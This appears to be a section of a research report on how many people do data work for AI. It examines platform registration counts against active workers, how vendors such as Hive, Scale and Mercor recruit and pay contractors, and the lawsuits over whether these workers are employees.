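DiPLab's *Microwork in Egypt* (2026) defines data work as repetitive, on-demand tasks on online platforms, then cites the World Bank's estimate for "this type of 'online gig work'". It thus presents a total for all online gig work as a total for data work, which is only one part of it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* labels the figures correctly, but presents them in an article about AI training and moves straight on to the exploitation of data workers. Many readers will therefore connect the figures with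 data workers. It isn't clear who first explicitly used the gig-work total for data work.

The figure of 163 million profiles has probably had a similar history. In WageIndicator's *The myth of automation*, Casilli says that estimates from the World Bank or Oxford suggest about 150 million data workers. Two of the three researchers who made the 163 million estimate worked at Oxford. In August 2026, Casilli discussed the World Bank's figures in the Democracy Now! interview *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South Are “the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself”*. The presenter said she was not sure how many of the gig workers were data workers. Casilli replied that he was "a bit suspicious" of the estimates, but said there were probably 160 million such workers in 2021.

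The number and the year match those in the study by Kässi and colleagues. If the figure came from there, it counts profiles on all kinds of freelancing platforms rather than people doing data work. The same study estimates that only 9.3 million people had ever completed a job on any of those platforms, about one-seventeenth of the number of profiles.

### How much online work is data work?

None of these studies measures the share of online work that is data work. The closest figure is for microwork, which consists of tasks that take seconds or minutes. According to the World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?*, 35.9 per cent of online gig workers do microwork, made up of 16.5 per cent who do only microwork and 19.4 per cent who also freelance. The share ranges from 26 per cent in Egypt to nearly 60 per cent in Argentina and Lebanon.

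Applying these shares to the total of 435 million gives 156 million people who do some microwork and 72 million who do only microwork. The survey's problems affect both estimates, which are also based on few answers, since 35.9 per cent of the 956 gig workers in the sample is only about 340 people.

Microwork is also a poor match for data work. The World Bank's list of typical microtasks includes labelling images and transcribing audio, but also liking social media posts, filling in surveys and solving the puzzles that websites use to block bots. On one large platform the researchers studied, 45 per cent of tasks involved collecting data, sometimes by visiting a business to check its details. The next most common tasks were improving websites' search rankings and sending traffic to them. AI developers might use some of the collected data, but the World Bank didn't record what clients did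 with it.

But some data work doesn't count as microwork. A translator who spends a week writing sample answers for a chatbot would probably count as a freelancer. The survey also took place a few months before ChatGPT appeared, so it predates much of the demand for this kind of work. The number of data workers could therefore be higher or lower than the number of microworkers.

Other measures give quite different shares. In the slides that accompany the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, platforms that offer only microtasks receive 10 per cent of traffic to online gig platforms, and general platforms, which offer microtasks alongside other jobs, receive another 39 per cent. A 2015 World Bank study put microwork's share of revenue lower, at 5 per cent of the online market in 2013 ($0.1 billion of $2 billion).

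Three of the global figures happen to be almost the same, but none of them is an estimate of data workers. Kässi and colleagues count 163 million profiles, the World Bank counts 154 million registered people, and 156 million people do some microwork according to the World Bank's survey. The similarity therefore doesn't show that independent studies agree on about 160 million data workers.

Most microworkers also work few hours. On the platform the World Bank studied, they typically worked less than ten hours a week. Only about 10 per cent devoted substantial hours to microwork and relied on it for a large part of their income. If the same were true of all 156 million, about 16 million people would work substantial hours and rely on the income.

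### Counts in single countries

Counting is somewhat easier in a single country, where researchers can examine the platforms one by one. In the best-known example, Tubaro and colleagues estimated that 260,000 people were registered in France, of whom about one in five worked at least monthly and perhaps one in seventeen was very active.

The top level had a different meaning in an earlier version. *How many people microwork in France?* (Le Ludec, Tubaro and Casilli, 2019) gave figures of 14,903 very active workers, most of whom were on the platforms at least once a week, and 52,337 "routine" workers, who were on them at least once a month. It described the remaining 266,126 as "casual" microworkers who alternated between inactivity and various amounts of work. The 2020 version redefined this level as registered people and explicitly included the smaller groups in it.

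Unlike "registered", the word "casual" suggests that all of these people worked at least sometimes. Even so, Polytechnique Insights' *How digital platforms use underpaid microworkers* describes the 260,000 as people who were "microworking at least occasionally" in 2019. It puts average pay at only €21 a month. At that rate, 50,000 regular workers would earn about €1 million a month in total.

The newer study of Egypt reports how much time people spend working, though it doesn't estimate a national total. The data workers DiPLab surveyed spent an average of 12.3 hours a week on platforms and earned about $59 a month, compared with a minimum wage of $147. It would take more than three of them to fill one 40-hour job. Since people who do little work are less likely to see a survey, the average across all account holders is probably lower.

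### Registered users compared with people at work

All three counts of registrations are much higher than the corresponding estimates of people at work, even though the researchers define work very differently.

| Source | Registered | Active | What counts as active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kässi and colleagues | 163 million profiles | 14 million profiles | Completed at least one job, at any time |
| World Bank | 154 million people | 52 million people | Estimated from monthly website visits |
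| Tubaro and colleagues | 260,000 people | 50,000 people | Does micro-tasks at least monthly |

The World Bank's survey appears to be an exception, because its figure of 412.5 million people who had worked in the past year is far higher than the 154 million registered. The survey covered only work that people found through a website or app, with a platform coordinating the payment. These people would normally have an account or use someone else's. If the survey is right, the count of registrations understates the market, and it must have missed either some platforms, as it did in China, or many people who share accounts. The survey doesn't show that large numbers of people work outside platforms.

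A total of registered users cannot show how many people do data work for AI. Kässi and colleagues treat business process outsourcing as a separate kind of work and leave it out. Their total of 163 million therefore omits an employee who labels images in an outsourcing firm's office and has never opened a platform account. It also includes people who do no data work, such as a designer who joined Freelancer years ago and never won a job.

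Registrations exceed people at work by about 154 million on the central figures of Kässi and colleagues, and by about 100 million on the World Bank's. As in the French example, registrations understate the workforce only if an even larger number of people work solely through other channels. Both figures cover all online work. Nobody has produced an equivalent figure for data work, because the platforms' totals don't separate people who label images from people who design logos.

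## How do managed vendors recruit and organise their workers?

Managed vendors sign up far more people than they have work for. They test and train these recruits, then decide who sees which task. They often publish how many people have signed up, but rarely how many are working. Much of what outsiders know about this system comes from Florian Schmidt, who studied it in 2018, when carmakers were buying more training data than ever before.

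For *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data* (2019), Schmidt logged in to platforms as a worker, read workers' forums and company advertising, and interviewed six chief executives and five workers. The executives had an interest in presenting their companies well. All five workers came from the platform Spare5, which had recommended most of them because they were particularly successful. The study is therefore better evidence of how vendors organise work than of how many people do it.

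Schmidt also couldn't find out which carmakers used which platforms. Many of the photographs that workers labelled showed streets near carmakers' headquarters in southern Germany, but the carmakers treated their suppliers as a trade secret and the platforms had signed non-disclosure agreements. An outsider therefore can't count the workers by starting from the clients.

### Why carmakers wanted a guarantee

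Self-driving car software is only as reliable as the labelled examples it learns from. By 2018, 55 companies had licences to test such cars in California, and all of them needed millions of labelled images. *Micro-work, Artificial Intelligence and the Automotive Industry* (Tubaro and Casilli, 2019) describes the car industry as one of the largest clients for this kind of work.

A carmaker that used Mechanical Turk had to build the labelling tools, train the workers and check the results itself. Young vendors, including Mighty AI, Hive, Playment, Scale and understand.ai, offered to do all of this and guaranteed at least 99 per cent accuracy. Schmidt thinks the guarantee probably changed the platforms more than anything else, because it made them responsible for the results. He doesn't report how the vendors measured accuracy or whether they achieved it.

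A simple example shows why a vendor can reach 99 per cent more cheaply than a client on an open marketplace. Suppose that workers are right 90 per cent of the time when they decide whether an object is a pedestrian. A client who knows nothing about them can ask several and take the majority answer. With three workers, the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time, and it takes five to get above 99 per cent. A vendor can instead have a trained checker review one worker's answers. If the checker corrects nine out of ten mistakes and adds no new ones, the remaining error rate is:

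0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

With this checking, two people achieve what takes five with majority voting. The example assumes that workers make mistakes independently. In practice, many would struggle with the same blurry photograph, which makes majority voting even less effective. A client could set up the same checking on an open marketplace, and some experienced clients stayed with Mechanical Turk because the new vendors charged much more.

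### How a photograph moves through the stack

The company with 100,000 street photographs in the earlier example now needs a label on every pixel, so it sends the photographs to a vendor. The steps below combine methods Schmidt describes at different vendors. Not all vendors use every step or follow the same order.

Software first estimates where the road, cars and pedestrians are in an image. It then directs workers to the areas where its estimates are least certain, so nobody has to trace the whole image by hand.

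The vendor splits the remaining work into small tasks and shows each one to workers who have qualified for that type. Each type has its own training path, and workers "level up" to reach harder, better-paid tasks.

Other workers and software then take turns checking the corrections. The vendor constantly tracks each worker's accuracy and gives feedback on it.

Vendors send some work only to selected groups of workers. Daryn Nakhuda of Mighty AI told Schmidt that his company sent new tasks to particular groups so that workers would learn the tasks faster. A vendor may also pass part of a job to an outsourcing firm in a poorer country, whose staff may never have opened an account on the vendor's site.

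Vendors compete partly by arranging these layers differently. understand.ai invested mainly in software and tried to reduce the number of workers it needed, while Playment concentrated on finding cheap workers and keeping them happy with game-like rewards. Two vendors could therefore use very different numbers of people to deliver identical images.

The vendors treated these workers as independent contractors, even though they trained and monitored them and controlled which tasks the workers could see. Schmidt considers this legally risky. CrowdFlower, which later became Figure Eight, settled a class action over the issue in 2015. Because a vendor has no reason to count contractors as employees, its published crowd size may be the only figure that covers them.

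### What $6.40 paid for

In mid-2018, Scale's website offered fully labelled images at $6.40 each. Labelling one image without software could take a person up to two hours. At that speed, the client paid $3.20 per hour of labour, before the vendor took its share. Schmidt concludes that vendors could not have paid Western minimum wages and made a profit.

Software only partly explains the low price. Schmidt estimates that experienced workers earned $1 to $2 an hour, so two hours of their time cost $2 to $4. Even if a person had drawn every outline by hand, the vendor would have had $2.40 to $4.40 left for checking, other costs and profit.

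The number of workers is hard to estimate from the number of images because nobody outside the vendor knows how much of the work the software does. An order for 10,000 images at two hours each takes 20,000 hours, or 125 people working full-time for a month. If software cuts the time to 30 minutes per image, the same order takes about 31 people. The client pays $64,000 in both cases, and the number of registered workers stays the same.

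### Recruiting more people than there is work for

Schmidt argues that having too many workers is part of the vendors' business model. Carmakers' demand came in waves, and vendors often couldn't smooth it out by serving several clients at once. Scale also charged $16 instead of $6.40 for an image that the client needed urgently. To fill urgent orders, a vendor needs many people who can start immediately, and it doesn't have to pay them while they wait.

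Speech data give vendors another reason to register people they rarely use. A voice assistant has to recognise speech in many accents, so the vendor needs recordings from many speakers but only a little from each. Schmidt found that this work, a speciality of Appen and Clickworker, paid much better than image labelling but came too irregularly for anyone to live on. A crowd of a million people can therefore be valuable to a vendor even if most work only a few hours a year.

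Most of the vendors Schmidt studied had little need to advertise for workers. People found them through friends, forums, YouTube videos and web searches. The three Venezuelans he interviewed recruited and trained friends and relatives, although they knew more competition would probably lower their pay.

Vendors sometimes recruit more actively. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Scale's subsidiary Remotasks ran a programme to attract Venezuelans by offering better conditions, including training and a minimum hourly wage, according to *How do platforms pay data workers?* by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro. TELUS Digital, a large Canadian outsourcing company that also sells AI data, advertises on an American university's jobs board. One advertisement, *Online Data Analyst United States Spanish speakers*, offered freelance work checking digital maps from home, with applications closing on 28 May 2026.

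People who sign up may still get no work. At Appen, they use a website called CrowdGen to look for projects, apply and qualify, according to Appen's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Appen has introduced features to limit the number of applicants when a project is nearly full, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates working conditions on platforms and surveyed Appen's workers with the company's cooperation.

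An inactive account may therefore belong to someone who has lost interest, is waiting for a project or isn't getting tasks from the vendor. On Spare5 and similar platforms, the most common complaint was "Why don't I see any tasks?" Workers couldn't tell whether they had made too many mistakes, lacked experience or weren't in the group the vendor had chosen to train.

Workers also have a reason to keep accounts they aren't using, because they can't take their reputation and qualifications to a new platform. Someone who leaves Spare5 for Hive may well keep the old account in case the work comes back, and both companies will then count that person.

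### The Venezuelan influx of 2018

In a later book chapter, *The Planetary Stacking Order of Multilayered Crowd-AI Systems* (2022), Schmidt describes four developments that came together in 2018. Carmakers and technology companies were racing to build self-driving cars, which created huge demand for accurate training data, and platforms were reorganising to supply it. At the same time, the Venezuelan economy collapsed, and hyperinflation left many educated Venezuelans with internet access in desperate need of income.

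Kevin Guo, Hive's chief executive, told Schmidt that the company's crowd grew from 100,000 to 300,000 in the first half of 2018. It gained up to 3,000 registrations a day, compared with an average of about 1,100. Schmidt estimated that Venezuelans made up around 75 per cent of Spare5's workforce throughout 2018, while their share at Hive rose from 55 to 75 per cent.

Schmidt based these shares on web traffic. *Wer den Algorithmus füttert* (2019), Böckler Impuls' summary of his study, describes similar figures as shares of the platforms' visitors. People who depend on a platform for their income presumably visit it more often, so Venezuelans' share of registered workers was probably lower than their share of the traffic.

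He concludes that at least 200,000 Venezuelans were looking for work on Hive and Spare5. That is plausible, but the true number could be lower. If the traffic shares also applied to Hive's 300,000 registrations, between 165,000 and 225,000 of those would be Venezuelan. Adding the Venezuelans on Spare5 would count many people twice, because workers moved back and forth between the two platforms. Böckler Impuls quotes Schmidt comparing them to harvest workers who move from place to place. If 200,000 Venezuelans had accounts on both platforms, the companies' totals would count them as 400,000 people.

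The estimate also measures how many people were looking for work rather than how many found it. Two older workers from Brazil and Italy told Schmidt that their earnings had fallen since the Venezuelans arrived, in one case from $100 to $50 a week. Pay for some tasks had dropped from five cents to two, and fewer tasks were available. The three Venezuelans he interviewed earned $20 to $50 a week at $1.50 to $2 an hour, which implies 10 to 33 hours of work a week. They were unusually successful, so most people who registered probably worked less.

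Hive's crowd tripled partly because Venezuelans needed money, so its growth is poor evidence of how much demand for labelling grew. Registrations can also stay the same when people work much more. The Pulitzer Center describes Fuentes, a Venezuelan whose side job became full-time when the economy collapsed. Someone in her position would count as one registered worker both before and after.

### One brand for clients and another for workers

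Many vendors use one name to sell data and another to recruit workers. Mighty AI's workers used Spare5, Hive's used Hive Work and Scale's used Remotasks. The websites for clients emphasised AI, while those for workers promised easy money from small tasks. Schmidt found that vendors were playing down the word "crowd", presumably because it suggested cheap labour and poor results. When they used it with clients, they advertised "known crowds" or "curated crowds" to show that they had selected and trained the workers.

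This can lead to double counting when researchers add up the workers on a list of platforms. A list that includes both Mighty AI and Spare5 may count the same 500,000 people twice. A company with two names can also end up in two categories. Schmidt treats Hive as a specialist vendor in his 2019 study, whereas Viana Braz and colleagues, citing his 2022 chapter, list Hive Work among the open marketplaces.

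Having separate websites for clients and workers made Schmidt's research easier. Clients had little reason to visit Remotasks, so he could use its traffic to estimate where the workers lived. He estimated that 31 per cent were in the Philippines and 31 per cent in India. Clickworker used the same website for clients and workers. About 27 per cent of its traffic came from the United States, but he couldn't tell how much of that came from workers.

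### Who counts a worker on Microsoft's platform?

Some technology companies run their own labelling platforms but use vendors to find the workers, an arrangement Gray and Suri discuss in *Ghost Work*. For example, Microsoft provides the tasks and the platform, the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), while vendors such as Clickworker recruit and pay the workers.

A worker with a Clickworker account can use it to join UHRS, a platform that belongs to Microsoft. Clickworker can include her in its total of registered users, even if she does all her work for Microsoft. Microsoft has a record of the tasks completed on its platform, but it doesn't employ her. If she also registers with a second vendor that supplies UHRS, both vendors may count her.

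UHRS can also distort surveys that ask how many platforms people use. In the Brazilian survey by Viana Braz and colleagues, 48.6 per cent of workers had used Clickworker and 14.9 per cent had used UHRS. Some of those who named both may have had only a Clickworker account. To correct for multi-homing, researchers divide total registrations by the average number of platforms per worker. If that average counts UHRS as a separate platform but the total includes no separate UHRS registrations, they will underestimate the number of people.

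Other vendors also recruit for large technology companies without naming them. TELUS Digital's *Content Reviewer* advertisement offers an estimated $14 an hour for rating results for "one of the world's leading search engines". Only one person per household may take part, and the company removes households that break the rule. This should reduce duplicate accounts, but it also gives couples who both want the work a reason to share an account.

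### The crowds that vendors claimed in 2018

Schmidt compared the crowd sizes that companies claimed in mid-2018 with their websites' rankings on Alexa, an Amazon-owned service that ranked sites by traffic. A lower number meant a busier site.

| Company | Platform for workers | Claimed crowd | Traffic rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mechanical Turk | 500,000 | 5,800 |
| Appen | Appen | 1,000,000 | 21,000 |
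| Figure Eight | Various | 5,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Clickworker | Clickworker | 1,200,000 | 35,000 |
| Mighty AI | Spare5 | 500,000 | 37,000 |
| Hive | Hive Work | 300,000 | 49,000 |
| Playment | Playment | 300,000 | 168,000 |
| Scale | Remotasks | No figure | 187,000 |
| Crowd Guru | Crowd Guru | 52,000 | 416,000 |

Schmidt considered a platform's traffic rank more meaningful than its claimed crowd size, and the two often don't match. Mechanical Turk and Mighty AI both claimed 500,000 workers, but Mechanical Turk ranked far higher. Hive and Playment both claimed 300,000, but Hive's site had much more traffic. A site's rank also falls when workers stop visiting, while its registration total can stay the same for years.

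Traffic doesn't measure how many people were working either. Like the World Bank's estimate of active workers, it includes people who found no tasks. On sites that clients also used, such as Mechanical Turk, some of the visits were by clients.

The companies' claimed crowds add up to almost 8.9 million, more than half of it from Figure Eight. Schmidt put Figure Eight's number in brackets and listed its platforms as "various". If Figure Eight obtained workers through other companies' platforms, some of its five million may also be counted in those companies' totals. Schmidt estimates that at least several hundred thousand people were producing training data for the car industry. That is far below the claimed total, partly because the platforms also did other work, but the gap shows that the total is a poor guide to the size of any one part of the market.

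He also listed two outsourcing firms, Samasource with 7,000 workers and CloudFactory with 3,000, but warned that these figures were not comparable with crowd sizes. If Samasource's 7,000 workers each worked 160 hours a month, they would supply 1.12 million hours a month. Hive's 300,000 registered workers would need to average 3.7 hours a month each to match that.

### What the newest totals count

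Appen now owns Figure Eight. If no worker had belonged to both companies' crowds in 2018, the two would have had about six million workers in total. But Appen (2026) still claims "more than 1 million skilled contractors" in its results for the first half of 2026. It may have left out Figure Eight's workers or removed inactive ones from its count. It may also have given the figure only as a minimum, as Amazon seems to have done with its 500,000.

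Appen calls these people "skilled" but doesn't say that all of them have passed a test or done paid work. It spent $54.3 million on crowd services in the six months, or about $9 a month for each of a million contractors, so most of them must have earned very little from Appen, if anything. The accounts list another $21.6 million for "project employees", two-thirds more than a year earlier, so some of its project work goes to people outside the crowd.

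Appen could probably publish a better measure. Its annual report estimates the carbon emissions of its suppliers and crowd partly from the hours that contractors worked in 2025, so the company must have at least an estimate of those hours. But the only crowd statistic in the report's non-financial data tables is a score for how willing contractors are to recommend Appen, which fell from 33 to 22.

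TELUS Digital (2026) reports more than 82,000 "team members" and, separately, an "AI Community" of over one million contributors. Its brochure *AI Data Solutions* describes the community as "annotators and linguists", which makes it sound more like a workforce than a list of people who have signed up. TELUS Digital does not say in either description how many contributors have worked, or when.

The table compares these totals with others from earlier in the report.

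| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, until 2026 | More than 500,000 | Sign-ups |
| Hive, mid-2018 | 300,000 | Sign-ups |
| Appen, August 2026 | More than 1 million | Contractors, possibly vetted, with no period stated |
| TELUS Digital, May 2026 | More than 1 million | Contributors, probably sign-ups, with no period stated |
| TELUS Digital, May 2026 | More than 82,000 | Team members across the whole company, including customer service |
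| Mercor, 2026 | More than 5 million | Profiles in its network |
| Mercor, 2026 | About 30,000 | People working in a week |

Mercor's figure of 30,000 is the only one that counts people who worked in a stated period. It is also by far the smallest in the table, even though Mercor claims the largest network.

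## How are contractors hired for a single client project?

Companies that sell expert-written data to AI developers recruit professionals online, use software to interview many of them, and hire them as self-employed contractors for one project at a time. A project may last for months or end within days, and contractors usually earn nothing between projects. A company's count of its contractors therefore depends heavily on whether it covers those who worked in a week, in a year or since the company began.

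The best-known of these companies are Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruits through its Outlier division. Handshake, a job-search site for people early in their careers, began offering AI training work in 2025, and smaller competitors include Micro1 and Alignerr. These companies are managed vendors, like the image-labelling companies Schmidt studied, but they mainly need people with professional knowledge. Demand is still growing. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to attract clients there, including Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

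### Why developers want grading criteria

Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), based on interviews with more than 30 workers, is the English original of the article about Katya, the content marketer who found work through Mercor. According to the article, the work changed because, by early 2025, people in the industry worried that training on sample answers and ratings produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test code automatically.

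Grading criteria, usually called rubrics, offer something similar for other professions. Suppose a developer wants a model to write better memos about whether one company should buy another. A banker writes a realistic request and a list of criteria, one of which might award two points for noticing that the target company must repay a large loan next year. The developer can then score thousands of memos against the list and train the model to score higher. The developer can reuse the rubric for every new attempt at the same request, whereas a label or rating applies to a single item. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, who is Mercor's chief executive and has an interest in selling rubrics, argues that developers need them more than raw text.

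Each rubric can create work for several people. One contractor writes it, another checks it, and others write an ideal answer or explain the reasoning behind it step by step. Developers sometimes want only requests that their model can't yet handle, and these become harder to find as models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one. His project then ended, and he had been out of work for five months when they spoke.

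A developer whose model is weak at chemistry may need chemists only long enough to produce one batch of data. The developer then pauses the project to see whether the data helped, and may come back asking only for organic chemists, or for biologists. As with carmakers' urgent orders, the vendor needs a reserve of people who can start quickly, but now in many different fields.

### What each hiring step adds to a count

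Katya reached Mercor's website through a LinkedIn advertisement, but closed the page when the company asked her to do a video interview with an AI. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she received an invitation to apply and did the interview. Mercor's staff review these interviews, according to Fortune (2026). She was now among the people Mercor had interviewed, but the company had not given or promised her any work.

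Vendors have little reason to limit the number of applicants. Contrary Research describes Mercor's interviews as 20-minute video assessments, and software can conduct any number of them. Mercor also pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars. Job advertisements are also a poor measure of how many people find work. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) mentions recruitment drives with more than 42,000 job posts, but one post may seek a hundred people and another may repeat an earlier post.

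Katya waited a few weeks for an offer. A former academic who wrote about the same process for Defector got an offer the day after the interview and was due to start the following day. The academic knew the client was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but nobody told Katya who her client was. Once she signed the contract, Katya was a contractor but not yet an active worker.

Mercor then added her to the project's Slack channel. Each task took several hours. The project paused after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. A count of paid workers would include her that week but might not include her the next.

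Katya's next offer arrived at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. On this project, managers announced new tasks on Slack and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. A project member who was asleep or at another job could earn nothing. A third project paid $8 an hour less. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three, which Dzieza says is not unusual. If "dozens" means 36, she adds the following to each count.

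| What the vendor counts | What Katya adds |
|---|---|
| Applications | 36 |
| People interviewed | 1 |
| Places filled on projects | 3 |
| People paid in a particular week | 1 or 0 |

Adding up the workers on each project can show growth when the same people have only moved between projects. In November 2025, Mercor ended Musen, a project on which contractors tagged Instagram videos for Meta. One of them told Dzieza that about 5,000 people were in its Slack workspace. Mercor then offered them places on a project called Nova at $16 an hour instead of $21, a 24 per cent pay cut, according to *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). Thousands accepted and found that the job was the same. A count of places filled on both projects would include them twice.

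### One week, one year or everyone so far

Three different counts of Mercor's workers come to about 30,000. Mercor gives that figure for the people working each week, and it also told Fortune that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80 per cent of them in the United States. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), republished from the New York Times, gives 30,000 as the number of contractors Mercor pays every day.

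These figures should be very different if people come and go quickly. Suppose that exactly 30,000 people work in every week, and that each stays for an average of L weeks before someone new takes their place. About 30,000/L people leave each week, so the number hired in a year is:

52 × 30,000 / L

The total number of people who worked during the year is these new people plus the 30,000 who were there at the start. The table shows the results for different values of L, assuming nobody who leaves comes back.

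| Average stay | Working in any week | Hired in a year | Worked at some point in a year | Worked at some point in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 30,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| 26 weeks | 30,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 | 150,000 |
| 13 weeks | 30,000 | 120,000 | 150,000 | 270,000 |
| 4 weeks | 30,000 | 390,000 | 420,000 | 810,000 |

The amount of work is the same in every row, as long as weekly hours don't change. If workers stay four weeks on average, a company could truthfully claim either 30,000 workers or 810,000.

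Mercor's weekly and yearly figures together match the first row, in which the average contractor stays for a year. Fortune reports that projects last weeks or months, so most people would have to move from one project to the next with few gaps. Mercor's rapid growth makes the figures harder to reconcile, because if many of its 2025 hires were additions rather than replacements, even fewer people can have left. One explanation is that the weekly figure includes everyone assigned to a project, even those who did no tasks that week. The daily figure is the least likely to be exact, because few contractors work every day.

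A lawsuit over a data breach provides something closer to a cumulative count. Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes a complaint of 1 April 2026 alleging that a cyberattack exposed the personal data of more than 40,000 people, including customers and current and former contractors. If the attackers obtained the records of everyone who had ever worked for Mercor, a total of 40,000 would imply very little turnover. But they may have obtained only some of the records, so the number is best read as a minimum.

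Mercor's competitors publish even less that is comparable to a weekly count. Scale claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, but that figure doesn't measure how many have worked. Surge AI advertises the prestige of its workers, who it says include Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals. Handshake was a job-search site before it sold AI training data, so a count of its users would consist mostly of people looking for other jobs.

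Any combined total would count many contractors more than once, because they often register with several of these companies while they wait for work. A list of platforms can also include the same company twice, as with Mighty AI and Spare5. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names both Surge and DataAnnotation, but according to Dzieza, Surge's workers do their tasks through the Data Annotation Tech website.

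The vendors' own staff numbers are almost useless for estimating the size of this workforce. Mercor had 30 full-time employees when it reached $50 million in annualised revenue, according to Contrary Research.

### How long people stay and how much they work

A contractor hired for short projects may work with the same vendor for a long time. Chris, a television producer who lost work to ChatGPT, told Dzieza that he had gone from one Mercor project to another and had no other source of income. He sometimes waited months between projects. The linguist had a year of steady work before his project ended. In a survey that asked only whether they had worked for an AI company in the past year, both would look like long-term workers, and so might Katya.

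Contractors can also become employees. Chloe Agape, who later sued Scale, joined the company as a contractor in November 2023 and had a full-time hourly job there by March 2024, according to Gazetteer SF. By then, she would have moved from the contractor count to the employee count.

Hours vary at least as much as length of stay. Fortune reports that some Mercor contractors log 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. The range may be so wide because the workforce, as Bianet describes it, includes underemployed writers and people who have lost corporate jobs, as well as people who already work full-time and do AI training in the evenings.

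Even the vendors' records of hours can be too low. Mercor's contractors use a program called Insightful, which tracks working time to the second. Chris feared losing his place if he exceeded the target time for a task, so he switched the program off while reading instructions and sometimes finished tasks unpaid. A retail expert had her target cut from eight hours a task to three and a half. She also switched Insightful off, and she used chatbots, which the vendors forbid, to help write her prompts. The vendor's records of her work would miss some human work and overstate how much of the result was human.

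*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 Communications Workers of America study, has the best evidence on unpaid waiting. AWU-CWA (the union's branch for workers at Google's parent company) and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week and earned $15 an hour.

Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, including 26 per cent who waited more than eight hours. Only 30 per cent said they received pay for time when no tasks were available. If everyone had waited for the shortest time consistent with their answer, the average would still be:

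0.40 × 3 + 0.26 × 8 ≈ 3.3 hours a week

That is about 11 per cent of the median paid week. The paid hours already include some of the waiting, but the true average is probably higher than 3.3 hours, since many people will have waited longer than the minimum.

The study calculates earnings of $22,620 a year from the medians by assuming 52 weeks of work at 29 hours. This assumption fits someone with a steady job better than a contractor whose projects keep stopping. The respondents appear to include both kinds of worker. About 23 per cent had health insurance from an employer, which self-employed contractors don't normally get, and one of the workers quoted rates search results for Google. The median of 29 hours may therefore be too high for project contractors.

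The sample is also small, and a union that campaigns for these workers may hear more from those unhappy with their conditions. But the findings on waiting are consistent with what Mercor's contractors told Dzieza. Mercor replied that its projects can "extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

Vendors don't fully control the timing of projects. An employee of a large data company told Dzieza that AI developers give little notice, and that a cancelled purchase can leave a thousand trained people without work. Dias describes an investigation by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, which found that five large technology companies used at least 30 suppliers of data work, with Amazon alone using 18. A client with that many suppliers can move a project from one to another.

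### Are these workers employees?

The dispute over whether vendors should treat these workers as employees began long before Mercor existed. In the United States, employees are entitled to a minimum wage and, in most cases, overtime pay, while independent contractors are not. Lawsuits over this question sometimes reveal how many people a company has paid.

Christopher Otey and Mary Greth did small tasks through Mechanical Turk for CrowdFlower, later called Figure Eight. In a case that began in 2012, they argued that the company wrongly classified its workers as contractors and paid them less than the minimum wage. CrowdFlower said the workers differed in important ways, including their tasks, how they did them and how they were paid, which would probably have prevented them from suing as a group. Only one other person had joined the two plaintiffs.

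In *Otey et al v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved a settlement of $585,507 without deciding whether CrowdFlower's workers were employees. The settlement covered people in the United States who had earned at least $5 from CrowdFlower's tasks on Mechanical Turk, an open marketplace, since October 2009. CrowdFlower estimated that there were 19,992 of them. The settlement left out people who had reached the same tasks through other websites, because both sides said they could not reasonably identify them.

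The court's order makes it possible to estimate how little most of the 19,992 had worked. It divided about $297,673 among them in proportion to their earnings, and the smallest payment was $2.09. If this went to someone who had earned exactly $5, each worker received 41.8 cents for every dollar earned, so their combined earnings were:

$297,673 / 0.418 ≈ $712,000

That is an average of about $36 each over almost six years. At $2 an hour, the total would pay for 356,000 hours of work, or about 30 full-time jobs over the period. The largest payment, $3,230.49, implies that one person earned about $7,700.

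Newer cases involve people who depend more on the work. Steve McKinney sued Scale in December 2024, alleging that it promised workers on Outlier $25 to $40 an hour but reduced or refused payment when tasks took too long, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Surge AI faces a similar case that also concerns unpaid training and testing, according to Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*.

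Both cases are in California, where the law presumes that a worker is an employee. The law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* explains that to overcome this presumption, a company must prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent business in that kind of work. King & Siegel represents workers in such disputes.

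The companies' main argument is about control. Scale says that contributors "choose when and how much they work", and Mercor emphasises that its work is organised by project. The plaintiffs reply that the companies set the pay, monitor people's screens and can remove anyone without notice. In some of the suits, they also argue that this is a new kind of work, that the vendors train people to do it, and that it can be done only on the vendors' platforms.

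Flexible hours support the companies' claim that they don't control the workers, although Katya's Sunday evening call suggests that this freedom is limited. But California's test requires a company to prove all three points, and a company that sells training data would probably struggle to show that producing it is outside its usual business. Federal law doesn't presume that workers are employees, so vendors have a better chance outside California. The Department of Labor issued a federal rule on contractor status in 2021 and replaced it in 2024, according to Public Citizen, and released another in November 2026, according to Littler's *Policy Week in Review* (2026).

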